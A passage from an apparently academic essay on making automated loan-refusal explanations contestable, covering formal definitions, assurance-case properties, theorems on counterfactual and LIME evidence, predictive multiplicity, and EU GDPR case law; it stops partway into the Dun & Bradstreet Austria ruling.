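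The lender would assert that it should refuse the applicant's loan, and she would deny it. The lender would reply that her two missed payments, income of 40 and debt ratio of 0.5 together put her below the threshold. She would dispute the missed payments, the lender would point to its records, and she would produce her bank statements. The outcome then depends on which document is stronger evidence, which the logic can't determine. A lender that ranked its own records above everyone else's documents would win every dispute about facts. Dignum and colleagues generally rank arguments based on the system's inputs as strongest, although they allow people to dispute inputs that contain factual errors. They leave many other rankings to the context, and note that people may also want to contest the list of permitted arguments.

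Leofante and colleagues also favour computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments which attack or support one another and works out which conclusions can be accepted. In their view, a contestable system has to explain its decisions, take the challenger's grounds as input, and revise its model if the challenge succeeds. Their example is a rule that refuses loans to people with career breaks. Someone who took parental leave could object that the rule is biased, and the remedy would be to add an exception.

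They set aside disputes about a person's inputs as "trivial" because correcting an input doesn't require changing the model. That may be reasonable for computer scientists, but it leaves out the applicant's whole complaint. Her practical difficulty is getting somebody to look at the bank statements. Both proposals are also at an early stage. Dignum and colleagues presented theirs in a conference track for speculative ideas, and Leofante and colleagues say complete systems will need considerable engineering work.

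### A formal definition and a score

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability as a property that enables affected people to challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's present outcomes or future decisions. The paper gives a mathematical version of this definition, with one condition for explanations and another for the system, and a way to measure how well a system meets it.

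The explanation condition requires that for every decision d and every stakeholder s, the explanation r leads to some action c that s is capable of taking:

∀d, ∀s, ∃r = E(d): r → c ∈ C, given P(s)

E is the explanation method, C is the set of available ways to challenge the system, and P(s) is what the stakeholder can do. An explanation that only a statistician could act on would fail this condition for most applicants.

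The system condition is that explanations and ways to challenge exist such that:

∀s, ∃x, d = A(x), r = E(d), c ∈ C: φ(c, d, A) = True

A is the system, x is an input, and φ is true when a challenge succeeds, either by correcting the decision or by leading to a wider response such as a model update or an audit.

This condition requires only that each stakeholder could successfully challenge the decision on some input x, which needn't be her own application. The lender could refuse ever to reconsider the applicant's case and still meet the condition, as long as she could successfully challenge some other decision. Even if x is her application, a challenge would count as successful if it led to an audit but left the refusal in place. The formula also includes the explanation r, but r doesn't affect φ, so a challenge can succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. P4 needs a stronger condition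 that applies to every wrongly refused applicant and to her own refusal.

Moreira and colleagues combine the two conditions with the success rate of the least successful stakeholder. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions were wrong. If a lender never made a mistake and its reviewers judged correctly, every challenge would fail, while many challenges to a careless lender could succeed.

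For practical use they provide a questionnaire, the Contestability Assessment Score. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, and adds up the results using fixed weights:

| Property | Weight | Rating in their bank loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 7 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 |
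| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 20 of 50 |

In the example, a bank uses a black-box model, explains refusals with LIME, and accepts appeals online but only in English. Moreira and colleagues report a score of 0.44, but the ratings in their table add up to 0.513. They predict a score of 0.85 if the bank adopts all their recommendations, but the corresponding column adds up to 0.96.

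The arithmetic is easy to correct, but adding up the ratings is a more serious problem. A system that let nobody challenge its decisions would get zero for openness and for ease of contestation, but with full marks on the other six properties it would still score 0.81, far above the bank that accepts appeals. Explainability alone has more weight than those two properties combined. The questionnaire is a useful list of things to ask about, but a high total can't support P4.

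### Seven properties to check

An assurance case can avoid that problem by making the essential properties separate claims, all of which have to be true. The lender could place seven under P4:

| Property | Claim the lender could test | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every refused applicant learns that a model made the decision and how to challenge it | Only the terms and conditions mention appeals |
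| Stated grounds | Each letter lists the recorded inputs and what each did to the score | The letter says only "credit history" |
| Usable channel | Applicants can appeal free of charge, in writing, by telephone or through a representative | The only channel is an online form in one language |
| Competent reviewer | The reviewer understands the model and considers evidence that it did not have | The reviewer sees only the score |
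| Power to change the outcome | The reviewer can reverse a refusal | The reviewer can only pass on comments |
| Time limit | The lender answers every challenge within 14 days | Reviews often take longer than the applicant can wait |
| Record | The lender can reproduce every refusal from stored inputs and the model version it used | The lender has overwritten the old model |

Most of these come from the literature that Alfrink and colleagues reviewed, and Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire includes clear timelines for appeals. The 14-day limit is only an example. A suitable limit depends on what the applicant needs the money for, and the law may set its own.

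A reviewer's competence is easy to confuse with her power to change a decision. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard without both the authority to decide differently and access to more information than the system provided. A reviewer who puts the same three inputs into the same formula will get −1.4, however senior she is. A reviewer who reads the bank statements and finds the error still can't correct the decision if the lender's software prevents her from changing the result. Human reviewers can also be biased and make worse decisions than the model, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing the two.

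A usable appeals channel needs to help the person appealing, because much of the work falls on someone who has already lost out and may not know which facts about her life matter. Alfrink and colleagues suggest live conversations with decision makers and representation by third parties. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the model and the subject well enough to help people look for grounds to appeal. Individual appeals can also hide a shared problem. If a software fault recorded a false missed payment for 500 borrowers, each of them might think it was an isolated mistake. Publishing past appeals, with privacy protected, would help them find one another.

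The record matters even for a model as simple as the lender's. Suppose that a month after the refusal, the lender changes the weight on missed payments from −0.8 to −0.6. A reviewer who then reran the application would get −1.0 and couldn't tell whether the original −1.4 had been right. Alfrink and colleagues therefore want organisations to log the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules in force at the time. Aler Tubella (2020) considers what assurances people need when they contest the output of a black box, and proposes combining established software engineering and rule-based methods.

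### Which claim supports which

The Alan Turing Institute's argument patterns use contestability to support explainability, as the lender does with P4. Most legal and philosophical writers do the reverse, treating explainability as support for contestability. Huang and Grote cite legal scholars who derive a right to explanation from the right to contest, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who bases that right on people's interest in advocating for themselves. Moreira and colleagues likewise treat explainability as the most important ingredient of contestability.

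Other researchers doubt that every kind of explanation helps people contest decisions. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu think that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than openness about the algorithm's inner workings does. After interviewing 14 experts, Schmude (2025) concluded that explainability and contestability share goals but rely on different mechanisms.

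The lender can't use both directions in the same case. If it argues that applicants can contest refusals because refusals are explainable, and that refusals are explainable because applicants can contest them, it has established neither. It can avoid the circle by supporting P4 with narrower claims, such as the seven above, that don't assume the goal. That still leaves the question of what P4 adds to the goal, and there are at least three ways to read it:

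- Contestability is part of what "explainable" means.
- Successful challenges are evidence that the explanations work.
- Contestability is a separate goal that explanations happen to serve.

Two extreme cases help to choose between them. In one, the lender sends the applicant its formula with her numbers filled in, and she understands every step but cannot appeal. In the other, the lender tells her only that she was refused, but a loan officer will reconsider any application in full, accepting new documents and without looking at the score.

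If "explainable" includes contestability, the refusal with the formula is not explainable, even though the applicant could explain it to somebody else. That is hard to accept as a description, and it conflicts with Chazette and colleagues' definition, which requires only that she understand. An organisation can adopt the broader meaning, and may have good reasons to, since an explanation that nobody can use does little for the person refused. It should then state that meaning in the context of the goal claim, so that readers don't take the word in its ordinary sense.

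When there is no appeal, treating successful challenges as evidence gives a more reasonable answer, because there are no challenges to count and the lender needs other evidence, such as a comprehension test. But this approach can mislead when applicants get a full rehearing. If 1,000 refused applicants ask for a rehearing and the officers approve 200 of them, the lender could report 200 successful challenges even though no explanation contributed to any of them. A success is evidence for the explanation only if the explanation contributed to it, for example because the letter listed two missed payments and the applicant replied with proof that she had made both.

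Treating contestability as a separate goal from explainability classifies both cases as one would expect. The formula without an appeal is explainable but not contestable, and the bare refusal with a rehearing is contestable but not explainable. Leofante and colleagues accept the second combination. They say that a loan applicant could contest an output whatever the reason for it, and would need an explanation only to contest the model's reasoning or the model itself. Treating the two goals as separate seems the best reading of contestability in general, but it would let a lender drop P4 and publish an explainability case that doesn't mention appeals. Anyone who relies on such a case should therefore ask for a second one about contestability.

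P4 is narrower than contestability in general, however. It claims that applicants can contest a refusal *given the explanation they received*, so it depends on both the explanation and the procedure. The formula without an appeal doesn't satisfy P4 because there is no procedure, and the rehearing doesn't support it because the applicant received no explanation to use.

P4 can fail even when the explanation and the appeals process are both good. Suppose the applicant's letter lists her SHAP values of −0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and −1.2 for missed payments, with a correct explanation, which she understands, that they compare her with the average applicant. The lender also has a free appeals service with expert reviewers who can correct any record within a week, but to use it she must identify the wrong entry on a form. Her letter doesn't list the entries or even include the number of missed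 payments the lender recorded. She might guess that something is wrong because she has never missed a payment, but someone who had missed one and had two on record would have no way to tell.

The lender could fix this by listing the payments in the letter, or by having staff go through the record with her by phone. The same letter could therefore support P4 at one lender and not at another. Separate tests of the letter and the appeals service would both have missed the problem. A better test would plant known errors in trial applications, send volunteers the real letters, and count how many get the errors corrected through the real appeals service. If a comparison group that received refusals without explanations did just as well, the lender would have evidence that its appeals service works, but not that its explanations help.

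## What an explanation can prove against a decision

P4 assumes that an explanation can give an applicant grounds to challenge a refusal. An applicant who reads that two missed payments counted against her, and knows that she missed none, has such grounds, but only because she knows something about her payments that the lender doesn't. Many applicants have no such knowledge and can only judge whether the explanation makes sense.

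### Explanations that clash with intuition

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes why people expect explanations to help them contest decisions. An explanation reveals the patterns a model relies on, and people use their background knowledge to spot those that look wrong. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which looked wrong to anyone with basic knowledge of the two illnesses. The pattern in the data was real, but asthma patients did better because they monitored their breathing, went to hospital earlier and were treated faster. A hospital that used the model to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk. Similarly, the developers of LIME found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly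 on snow in the background.

Selbst and Barocas think such examples make intuition look more dependable than it is. In both cases, people could recognise the pattern, knew enough to see the problem, and could tell a story about how it arose. Such stories may be unreliable. While writing their article, they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been standing in the snow, and they suspect that the opposite error would have seemed just as natural. If the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor wouldn't have known whether the pattern was a mistake or a discovery. People value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so discarding every strange pattern would discard valid ones too.

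Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know how the developers built the model, for instance whether a lender set out to minimise defaults or to maximise profit. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that even when a person's intuition is right, its conflict with an explanation is usually not enough proof to overturn the decision.

### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Their argument starts from what would make a decision wrong by the decision maker's own standards. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about:

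d*(i) = y

For the lender, y is 1 if person i would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. Nobody can observe y when the application arrives, so the lender has to estimate it from the inputs and accept some risk of error. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it is the right one given the person's true inputs and the risk that the decision maker has chosen to accept:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

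Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with inputs x would repay, and τ is the threshold, 0.5 for the lender. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of p(x) and the inputs on record, and either can be wrong.

Suppose 20% of people with the applicant's true inputs would repay. Refusing her is then epistemically correct, even if she is one of the 20%. If 60% would repay, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she is one of the 40% who would default.

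A "normatively correct" decision can still be morally wrong, because the lender might have bad aims or an unreasonable threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues set those disputes aside. They expect most disagreements to end in negotiation rather than in court, and an organisation that stands by its principles should accept an argument based on them. Such an argument works only if the lender minds refusing people who would have repaid, and a lender with more good applicants than money to lend might not mind much.

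The two definitions give the upper levels of a scale with four levels:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The refused applicant would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true inputs warrant approval | Incorrect inputs, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for some similar set of inputs | Counterfactuals or anchors that clash with a correct intuition |
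| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives the wrong probability for some similar set of inputs | LIME results that clash with a correct intuition |

When the recorded inputs are correct, the lower three levels are linked by implications that run in only one direction. If the decision about the applicant is wrong, then a decision somewhere in her neighbourhood is wrong, and a wrong decision requires a wrong probability. An applicant who finds a wrong probability somewhere nearby therefore hasn't shown that anything is wrong with her refusal. Normative contestability is a stronger ground for reversal than epistemic contestability, but a decision can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable, as the applicant in the 20% illustrates.

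### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues prove one theorem for each of three explanation techniques and use a small artificial model to show the limits of each. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, so the correct policy is to approve everyone with x of at least 0.5. The model's estimate of that probability rises as 2x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − 2x, so it approves only people with x between 0.25 and 0.75. In this example, "nearby" means within 0.1.

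Theorem 1 combines a counterfactual explanation with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If the intuition is correct for a person and her counterfactual, but the two get different decisions, one of those decisions must be wrong, though not necessarily hers. In the artificial model, someone at 0.2 is refused and someone at 0.26 would be approved, but the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so approving the second person would be the mistake.

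Showing that there is an error "somewhere" still seems more useful than it sounds. Exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, and a reviewer who knew nothing else would have as much reason to suspect the refusal as the approval. That should be enough to trigger a review, even though it isn't enough to overturn the refusal.

The weak point is the intuition that similar applicants should be treated alike. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the older one can legally take out a loan. Any threshold separates similar applicants in this way. With the applicant's debt ratio and record held fixed, an income of 67.9 gives a score of −0.005 and a refusal, while an income of 68.1 gives 0.005 and an approval. If the lender's probabilities are right, both decisions are epistemically correct. Search methods look for the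 closest counterfactual, which tends to lie just across the threshold, so they often produce the pairs for which the intuition is least reliable.

Some pairs are more suspicious. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for slightly more money should help. But the tree, which they had allowed to grow without limit, was correct on only 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been correct on about 70%. The example shows that a counterfactual can expose a bad model, but it doesn't show how often one would expose an error in a good model.

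Theorem 2 is about LIME and the intuition that an input should push the probability in a known direction. Suppose that repayment really does become more likely as income rises, but LIME gives income a negative weight. The model must then have some probability wrong nearby, provided that LIME samples the inputs independently within the neighbourhood and its linear approximation fits well enough:

E[(g − p̂)²] < Var(wₖπₖ)

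The left side is the average squared difference between LIME's approximation g and the model's estimate p̂. The right side is the variance of income's contribution to g, which is wₖπₖ, where wₖ is income's weight and πₖ is its sampled value. If all the model's nearby probabilities were right, they would rise with income, and a falling line couldn't fit them that closely.

A model can estimate a probability wrongly and still make the right decision. For someone at 0.6 in the artificial model, LIME finds a slope of −2 that fits perfectly, although the true slope is 1. The model estimates 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that person. Similarly, the refused applicant could prove that her probability of repayment was 0.25 rather than 0.20, and the lender would still be right to refuse her.

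Theorem 3 pairs an anchor with a rule about what is enough for the opposite decision. Suppose experienced loan officers know that, among applicants similar to her, an income above 45 is enough to make approval correct. Among the same applicants, the anchor "two or more missed payments" guarantees refusal. Someone earning 46 with two missed payments satisfies both rules, so the lender must be wrongly refusing people like that. If the anchor held for only 95% of the applications it covers, those satisfying both rules would have to make up more than 5% of similar applications to prove an error, because otherwise they might all be exceptions to the anchor.

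The refused applicant earns 40, so the officers' rule doesn't apply to her and her refusal may be correct. If she earned 46, the rule alone would show that the refusal was wrong, and she wouldn't need the anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample also depends on someone the rule doesn't cover. The rule calls for refusal below 0.5, and that person is correctly approved at 0.55. The clash reveals an error at 0.49, where the model approves someone it should refuse.

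All three theorems assume that the intuition is correct, so in practice a clash with it will often prove less. They cover only three techniques, each paired with one kind of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion for other techniques but haven't proved it. An error somewhere nearby may matter more to an auditor, who can treat it as a defeater for a claim about the model's accuracy without knowing which applicant it harmed.

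### Proving that the record is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is proof that the recorded inputs are incorrect. Suppose both missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. The lender tells the applicant in its letter that it would have approved her with no missed payments, so she knows which record to check. She proves that the payments aren't hers, the lender reruns the formula with zero missed payments, and her score rises from −1.4 to 0.2. Her challenge succeeds because she proved the record was wrong, though the counterfactual helped her find the mistake.

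Theorem 5 gives the general form. If the model's decisions are epistemically correct, the applicant proves what her true inputs are, and the model would decide differently on those inputs, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. A lender that denied the assumption about the model, strong as it looks, would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone. The proof also requires only that the model be right about the corrected inputs, which is less than the theorem assumes. Whether the model is right about them could still matter here, since the corrected probability is 0.55, not far above the threshold.

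The letter might not have helped the applicant, because it could have told her instead that she would have got the loan with an income above 68. That counterfactual is equally true, but it gives her no reason to check her payment record. Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because of her debt-to-income ratio. The cause might be a clerical error, outdated data or a wrong formula for the ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain value would have been enough, she could calculate that hers was already lower. But such errors are more or less random, and nothing ensures that she gets the counterfactual that reveals hers. Huang and Grote would have the bank confirm her details with her instead.

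This is another reason for the lender's letters to list the recorded inputs. They should also say how the lender calculated the debt ratio. Selbst and Barocas had already noticed a similar limit in the original proposal for counterfactual explanations. The proposal's only example of a counterfactual leading to a successful challenge involves inaccurate or missing data, not a bad inference by the model.

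### Facts that the model never considered

An applicant can also accept her record and the model but point to a fact the model leaves out. Suppose she did miss both payments, but only because a computer failure at her bank blocked her transfers. The formula has no input for why she missed them. The repayment rate may be 20% among everyone with her three inputs, but it could be far higher among people who missed payments because of a bank's mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would change the epistemically correct decision.

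Huang and Grote describe the same situation as a failure to generalise. Their example is Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not have been at high risk if he weren't vegan, which makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and Huang and Grote say that patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. His diagnosis is a reason to think he is one of the people the model gets wrong. The explanation helps by showing him which assumption to attack, but he still needs to know about diet, anaemia and his own condition to see that the assumption is wrong in his case.

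The philosophical basis for overruling evidence is the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Theorem 6 is a statistical version of this principle. On average, the best possible model using a set of inputs and further ones makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible model using the original set alone.

This holds at the lender's threshold of 0.5, but not at every threshold. Suppose a cautious lender approves only people whose probability of repayment is above 0.9, and everyone in some group has a probability of 0.92. It approves them all and is wrong about 8%. New evidence then divides the group into two halves with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.85. The lender now refuses the second half, of whom 85% would have repaid, and its error rate across the group rises to 43%. It makes more mistakes with the new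 evidence, but still benefits if defaults cost it much more than lost customers. For thresholds other than 0.5, the theorem therefore has to weight the two kinds of error by their cost.

The principle is harder to apply, because the lender has no model of people whose banks failed them and so can't calculate a new probability for the applicant. She has to argue that the failure explains the missed payments and that she is therefore likely to repay, and a reviewer has to use judgement. Sometimes nobody could have proved at the time that refusing an applicant was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant whose circumstances all point to default but who later wins the lottery and repays the loan.

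### Equally accurate models that disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are equally accurate overall disagree about one person. Suppose the applicant's data are right, she did miss both payments, and she has no further facts to offer. The lender trains 20 more models on the same past loans, varying choices it had no firm reason to make either way, such as how strongly to discourage large weights or whether the effect of missed payments should level off. All 20 are about as accurate as the model it uses, but 13 refuse her and 7 approve her.

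Under Theorem 4, the probability that a model chosen at random from this process gives her an epistemically incorrect decision is at least the smaller of the two shares:

P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

The theorem holds because either approval or refusal is correct, and every model that makes the other decision is wrong. The share of wrong models is therefore at least the smaller of two shares, the models that approve the applicant and the models that refuse her. For this applicant, the estimate of that minimum is 7/20, or 0.35. The theorem assumes that her inputs are correct, so she can't combine it with a claim that the payments belong to somebody else.

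The 0.35 is the probability that a model chosen at random from the 20 would approve her, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If she should be refused, the seven models that approve her are wrong, and if she should be approved, the other 13 are wrong and so is the lender. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either case is.

The number is also uncertain, because with only 20 models, the share that would approve her in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement. If the models were evenly split and the lender trained only two, they would agree half the time, so the estimated disagreement would average 0.25 instead of 0.5. Even complete agreement wouldn't clear the lender, because 20 models trained on the same bad sample of past loans could all make the same mistake.

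The lender also has to decide which models count as equally accurate. One definition includes every model whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance ε of a reference model f₀, as in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026):

R(ε) = {f : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε}

If the lender's model is wrong about 20% of test cases, a tolerance of one percentage point admits models that are wrong about 21%, and a larger tolerance might admit more models that approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to require that all the models come from the same selection process, so that they reflect the same background knowledge of the developers and have similar accuracy. They also want the lender to sample the models without looking at the applicant's data, so that it can't keep only the models that agree with its decision.

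Both definitions keep the training data fixed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that decisions can also change when the training data vary, so the applicant's 0.35 does not include this source of disagreement.

Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, unless the decision maker has good reason to think its model is better than the others. That seems too strong for this applicant. If there is no reason to prefer any of the 20 models, the natural way to combine them is a majority vote, which she loses 13 to 7. If 13 had approved her, the lender would have had to explain why it was relying on a model that most of the equally good models contradicted. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) claims more cautiously that someone refused by one model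 and approved by an equally accurate one may have grounds to question the decision.

The seven approvals do help a reviewer decide what to investigate. Models can reach different decisions about an applicant because they all put her close to the threshold, or because they give her very different probabilities. The lender's model gives this applicant 0.20, while seven others give her more than 0.5, so the same inputs lead to very different predictions. More information about her could help to resolve the difference.

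If a loan officer makes the final decision, these numbers may overstate or understate how much model disagreement matters. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether such disagreement affects human decisions.

### Forbidden features

So far the applicant has had to show that the lender was wrong about her inputs or her chance of repaying, but she doesn't have to show either if she alleges discrimination. Suppose a rule forbids lenders to consider place of birth, but the lender's formula also subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone born abroad. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no missed payments would score 0.2 if she had been born in the country, but she scores −0.3 and is refused because she was born abroad. The counterfactual "you would have been approved if you had been born here" is then enough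 for a challenge.

The counterfactual is enough because the rule forbids the decision from depending on whether she was born abroad, and according to the counterfactual, it did. She doesn't have to prove that she would repay. Even if people born abroad default more often in the lender's data, so that the evidence supports the refusal, she would still have a good complaint.

This is mostly compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion that explanations alone can't enable people to overturn decisions, because the two papers set different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues require evidence that justifies reversal because the decision maker misjudged the person, and they explicitly set ethical grounds aside. Huang and Grote accept moral and legal grounds and require only enough evidence to trigger a review. The theorems therefore don't cover the applicant born abroad, but the general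 conclusion about explanations is too broad if it includes cases like hers. Once the rule removes place of birth from the formula, her score is 0.2, so the same counterfactual supports a reversal as well as a review.

Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. His rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. He needs the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview, because without it he couldn't claim that the test kept him from getting the job. He would still have to show that his condition caused the low score and that it wasn't relevant to the work. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might not be able to show either.

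A counterfactual about a forbidden feature can also miss discrimination. If a model has no input for race but uses postcodes in a segregated city, changing a person's recorded race wouldn't change the decision. Even when a counterfactual shows that a decision depended on the forbidden feature, it covers only one person and doesn't establish that the model treats a whole group worse.

### Choosing which counterfactual to reveal

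To rule out this kind of discrimination, someone has to test forbidden features in combination as well as separately. Suppose a job applicant scores −0.8, and being white or being a man would each add 0.5. Neither change alone would get her an interview, but both together would raise her score to 0.2. With two such features, each with one alternative value, there are three counterfactuals to check. With five there are 31, and with ten, 1,023. Each takes little computation, but Huang and Grote point out that the number grows exponentially, and a thousand are too many to list in a refusal letter.

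The usual ways of choosing a few counterfactuals can hide evidence of discrimination. Counterfactuals for recourse have to involve features people can change, and people mostly can't change inadmissible features such as race and age. A tool that filters out unchangeable features will therefore remove that evidence. Choosing the smallest change has a similar effect. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer's measure of distance might count the extra year as the smaller change, but the counterfactual about race is no less damaging. Huang and Grote would let him use any counterfactual that changes an inadmissible feature, provided that the decision's dependence on that feature is robust enough to justify a review.

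An organisation can also practise *explanation hacking*, which means deliberately selecting, from several true explanations, the ones that serve its own interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe the danger in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), which is mainly about explanations meant for recourse. The organisation has many explanations to choose from because different methods can yield different explanations and a single method can yield several, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou observe. A lender that suspected a fault in its payment records could tell every refused applicant how much more income they needed. Each letter would be accurate and easy to understand, but useless for finding the fault. P1, P2 and P3 would still hold, but P4 would fail.

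Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose making explanations aim at understanding. Huang and Grote don't think that is enough, because an applicant might understand the main reason for her refusal and never learn that a different race would also have changed the result. They suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly recommend "what-if" access to the model's output for inputs the decision subject chooses. The applicant could ask what would happen with no missed payments and learn that the lender would approve her. This wouldn't prove that the missed payments weren't hers, but she would know that it was worth collecting documents to prove it.

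Letting her choose the questions makes explanation hacking harder and uses what she knows about her own life, but it also requires her to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with headaches who knows everything about her daily habits but not which of them might be the cause. If she has only a few queries, she could test the most likely explanation first or spread the queries over different subjects, such as debts, payments and personal characteristics. A case worker who had seen earlier challenges could help her decide. Huang and Grote also suggest giving her a model card, a short document about a model's performance and design, with a summary of the inputs that matter most on average.

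### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Lenders might object that people who know how a model works will game it. Huang and Grote take this seriously, partly because people who are already well off can usually adjust their applications more easily, which could increase inequality. Advice about recourse has a related problem. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow such advice, they may change the data on which the lender refits its model. The new model may then have a different approval threshold, and the advice may no longer work.

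Most of this concerns future applications. The applicant isn't gaming anything by having her namesake's missed payments removed, because they were never hers. Evidence offered to overrule a decision is easier to fake, so reviewers would have to check documents, as they do in other disputes. Query access carries the greatest risk, since an applicant who learns about the model while contesting one refusal can use that knowledge in her next application.

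Queries could also reveal trade secrets. The lender's formula contains four numbers. If each query returned a probability, the applicant could work out all four from her own result and three well-chosen queries. Answers of "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less, and she would need only one to learn that removing the missed payments would change the decision. Applicants could pool their answers, so a limit on queries per person reduces the risk without removing it. Huang and Grote also mention methods for protecting private information in counterfactuals, and these also require a limit on queries. They accept that limiting queries lowers the chance of finding an error, and think the right balance depends on what is at stake.

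The last objection is the burden on organisations. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a lender would have to train several models that all meet its standards of fairness and accountability, and that answering everyone who submits new evidence could take a lot of work. They reply that without such evidence the right to contest may mean little, and that an organisation which can't support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much burden is tolerable, but note that the alternatives have drawbacks too. For example, if independent institutions certified models as regulators approve medicines, the people affected would lose their part in checking decisions.

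Some kinds of evidence take the lender much more work than others. Printing three recorded inputs in a letter takes almost none. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes listing every equally accurate model as generally intractable, but Theorem 4 requires only a random sample, and the lender can use the same 20 models for all its applicants until it retrains. Overruling evidence takes the most work because a person has to read it. Freiesleben and colleagues think it matters most when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about someone, so the lender can prioritize those cases. An applicant whom seven of 20 models would approve has a stronger claim on a reviewer's time than one whom all 20 refuse. But all 20 models can refuse someone because they use the same false record, so the lender should first check the inputs with every applicant.

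## What the law requires of explanations and challenges

The law often entitles applicants to reasons for a lender's decision and to have their challenges heard. An explainability case that commits the lender to less than the law requires will not satisfy a regulator. But meeting the legal requirements may not be enough to establish P4, because legal duties vary and many don't require the lender to change a wrong decision.

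### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can still automate refusals if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under Article 22(3), a lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

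Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation among the safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret a regulation and create no duties themselves. Article 15(1)(h) is binding, and gives anyone who asks a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant the reasons for one person's result or only a general description of the system. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thought opinion had shifted towards a right to explanation. It cited Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who read the article as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

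Pikamäe was advising on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse somebody a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes or ends a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would have to give the explanation, even if it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

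The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much an organisation has to explain. It also does not cover decisions in which a person has real influence. If a loan officer reads each applicant's bank statements and often departs from the model's recommendation, the decision is probably not "solely" automated, and Article 22 may not protect the applicant.

### What an organisation has to explain

The main ruling on the content of an explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

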